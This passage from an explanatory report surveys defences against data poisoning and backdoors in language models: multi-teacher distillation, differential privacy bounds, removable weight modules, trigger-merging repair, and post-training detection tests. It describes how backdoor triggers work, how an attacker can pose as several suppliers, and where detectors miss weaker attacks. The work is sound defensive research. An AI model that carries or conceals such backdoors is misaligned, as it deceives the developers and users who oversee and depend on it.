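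Under one version of the rule, a token becomes more likely only if every teacher has learned to favour it. Suppose the original model gives a token a 10% chance. If two teachers raise this to 40% and 25%, the rule uses the smaller increase and gives 25%. If one teacher raises it to 40% and the other leaves it at 10%, the rule keeps 10%. (It then adjusts all the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.)

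This removed some effects that nobody could have found by reading the data. In one test, training on lists of numbers made one teacher model prefer pandas and another prefer eagles, while both also learned to end their answers with a joke. The final model kept the joke in 86% of answers, but its preference for the two animals was 0.55 percentage points above the original model's.

In a more practical test, all four teachers learned to classify users' requests, and one to three of them also trained on bad medical advice. The final models classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, up from 66% for the original model, and 2.5% to 5% of their medical answers were bad. But all four teachers had the same classification data, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when suppliers collect their data independently.

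The method has no proven limit on harmful items. It also fails if too many sources share the same problem, which an attacker can arrange by posing as several suppliers. Narang and colleagues tried a looser rule that required only three of the four teachers to agree. Under that rule, 1 of 80 medical answers was bad with one bad teacher, and 36 of 80 were bad with three.

### Why differential privacy doesn't give a useful limit

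Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. During training, the developer typically caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. Researchers developed the method to protect people whose data appears in a dataset, but it also limits the effect of a poisoned example.

The limit depends on a number called ε. Changing one training item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance in most versions. With an ε of 1, one poisoned example can make a harmful outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely.

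The effects of several items multiply, so *k* items can change the probability by a factor of up to e^(kε). *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a limit on what an attacker can achieve from this. With an ε of 1 and 250 poisoned examples, the factor is e^250, which is more than 10^108. Since no probability can exceed 1, a limit this large doesn't constrain the attacker.

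Suppose training on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model with some harmful behaviour. With an ε of 1, ten poisoned examples could raise this chance to at most 2.2%, but with 14 there is no limit. Keeping the chance below 1% would require an ε of about 0.19 or less for the 49 items that the audit couldn't rule out, and below 0.04 for 250 items.

Language models are far from such values. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters, trained with an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. In the one-in-a-million example, an ε of 2 gives no protection against seven poisoned sequences. An average poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' experiments would fill more than one sequence, so four such documents could be enough to remove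 the protection.

Real attacks may do less damage than the theory allows, as Ma and colleagues found when they tried some on simple models. However, *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes an early study in which differentially private training gave some protection against certain poisoning attacks but did poorly against backdoors. A company could still try it as an extra defence, but would have to measure the benefit.

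### Confining unwanted knowledge

Another approach is meant for screens that catch many harmful items but miss others. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) keep the items the screen recognises and use them to train a small part of the model, and the developer later removes that part. The research came mainly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

Before training, the developer sets aside some of the weights in each layer for the unwanted subject. Text that the screen flags as about that subject can change only those weights. When the model trains on text known to be harmless, the developer switches those weights off, so the model learns to work without them. Text without a reliable label trains the whole model normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

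This can remove much of what the model learned from items the screen missed, because once the reserved weights hold some knowledge of a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. In one test, the researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, one model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a "leakage" of about 0.7%. For the largest model in this test, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

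The researchers also removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Their method removed more of it than deleting the biology articles did, probably because other articles contain biology too. The method made training about 5% to 6% less efficient. Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did for a model treated with a standard unlearning method.

These models had at most 254 million parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested a related method on models with up to five billion. The method gives each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, its own removable module. With accurate labels, removing a module worked nearly as well as never training on that subject. When half of the data had no labels, removing a module worked better than filtering. Anthropic hasn't applied the method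 to its production models.

The researchers removed labels at random in these tests, so the unlabelled text resembled the labelled text. A real detector tends to miss unusual or disguised items, and these mistakes are usually harder for the method to handle. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. The method also needs enough recognised examples to establish where the unwanted knowledge should go. If a screen misses all 50 examples of an unfamiliar backdoor, nothing directs them to the removable part.

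### Repairing a model after training

More training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained backdoors into the Pythia model that made it switch from English to German, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate slowly fell. Every backdoor had worked almost perfectly before the clean training, but how fast each one faded depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier data. One backdoor initially faded faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so an early decline doesn't reliably predict how much of a backdoor will remain.

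*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on clean data completely removed backdoors triggered by headlines about future events, but that other backdoors survived. A company therefore can't assume that its normal safety training will remove a backdoor.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, propose a more deliberate repair. The developer adds examples with its own harmless triggers to the training data, each followed by a string of random words, and then trains the model to answer normally when those triggers appear. Kim and Lee hope that the model handles all its backdoors in a similar way, so that breaking the known ones also breaks any that an attacker planted.

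Kim and Lee tested this on models that gave abusive answers after one of four kinds of trigger. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on 128 clean examples removed one backdoor almost entirely but left the other three working at least 80% of the time. The new method used the same examples and reduced the attack success rate below 1% for all four triggers, on both Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B.

The repair made the models worse at answering ordinary requests, particularly Qwen3-8B, which answered 77% to 81% of test requests properly, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data. The attacks were also very large, with poison making up 20% of about 52,000 examples. A backdoor learned from a few dozen examples might be easier to break because it is weaker, or harder to break because the model represents it differently from the developer's own triggers.

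### Testing the finished model

Testing the finished model can reveal damage that data screening can't detect, including the effects of examples that look harmless one at a time. Such a test, like the safety evaluation Microsoft runs after fine-tuning, measures the model's behaviour, so its result doesn't depend on how well the detector or auditors recognise harmful data.

But the result applies only to the kinds of prompts tested, and random prompts will rarely include an unknown trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 random prompts has only a 1% chance of including it.

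Some newer tests look for changes without knowing the trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* looks for attacks like those in PoisonForge, where the task itself is the trigger. It compares the fine-tuned model with the original on 141 tasks and picks the three where their predictions differ most. It then has both models write answers for those tasks and searches for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the original's.

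This test needs access to the original model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. It also misses weaker attacks. The average PoisonForge attack, at 38.8%, would normally fall below the 60% cut-off. Lowering the cut-off would catch more attacks but could also flag legitimate changes in style.

No detector is likely to find every backdoor. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) identifies conditions under which spectral and curvature-based methods, two mathematical ways to look for traces of a backdoor in a model, cannot detect one. Other methods might still work, but a clean result from one detector is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

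The company can at least test the cues it knows about. Conditional misalignment appears when a prompt resembles the harmful training data, so testers could write prompts that use each supplier's templates, system prompts, recurring names and main subjects, then compare the model's answers with its answers to ordinary prompts.

The company could also try Clarke and colleagues' untested proposal to remove or standardise features that mark a supplier's data. If it does, it should keep a separate record of who supplied each item, so it can still trace a bad item or train a different model for each source.
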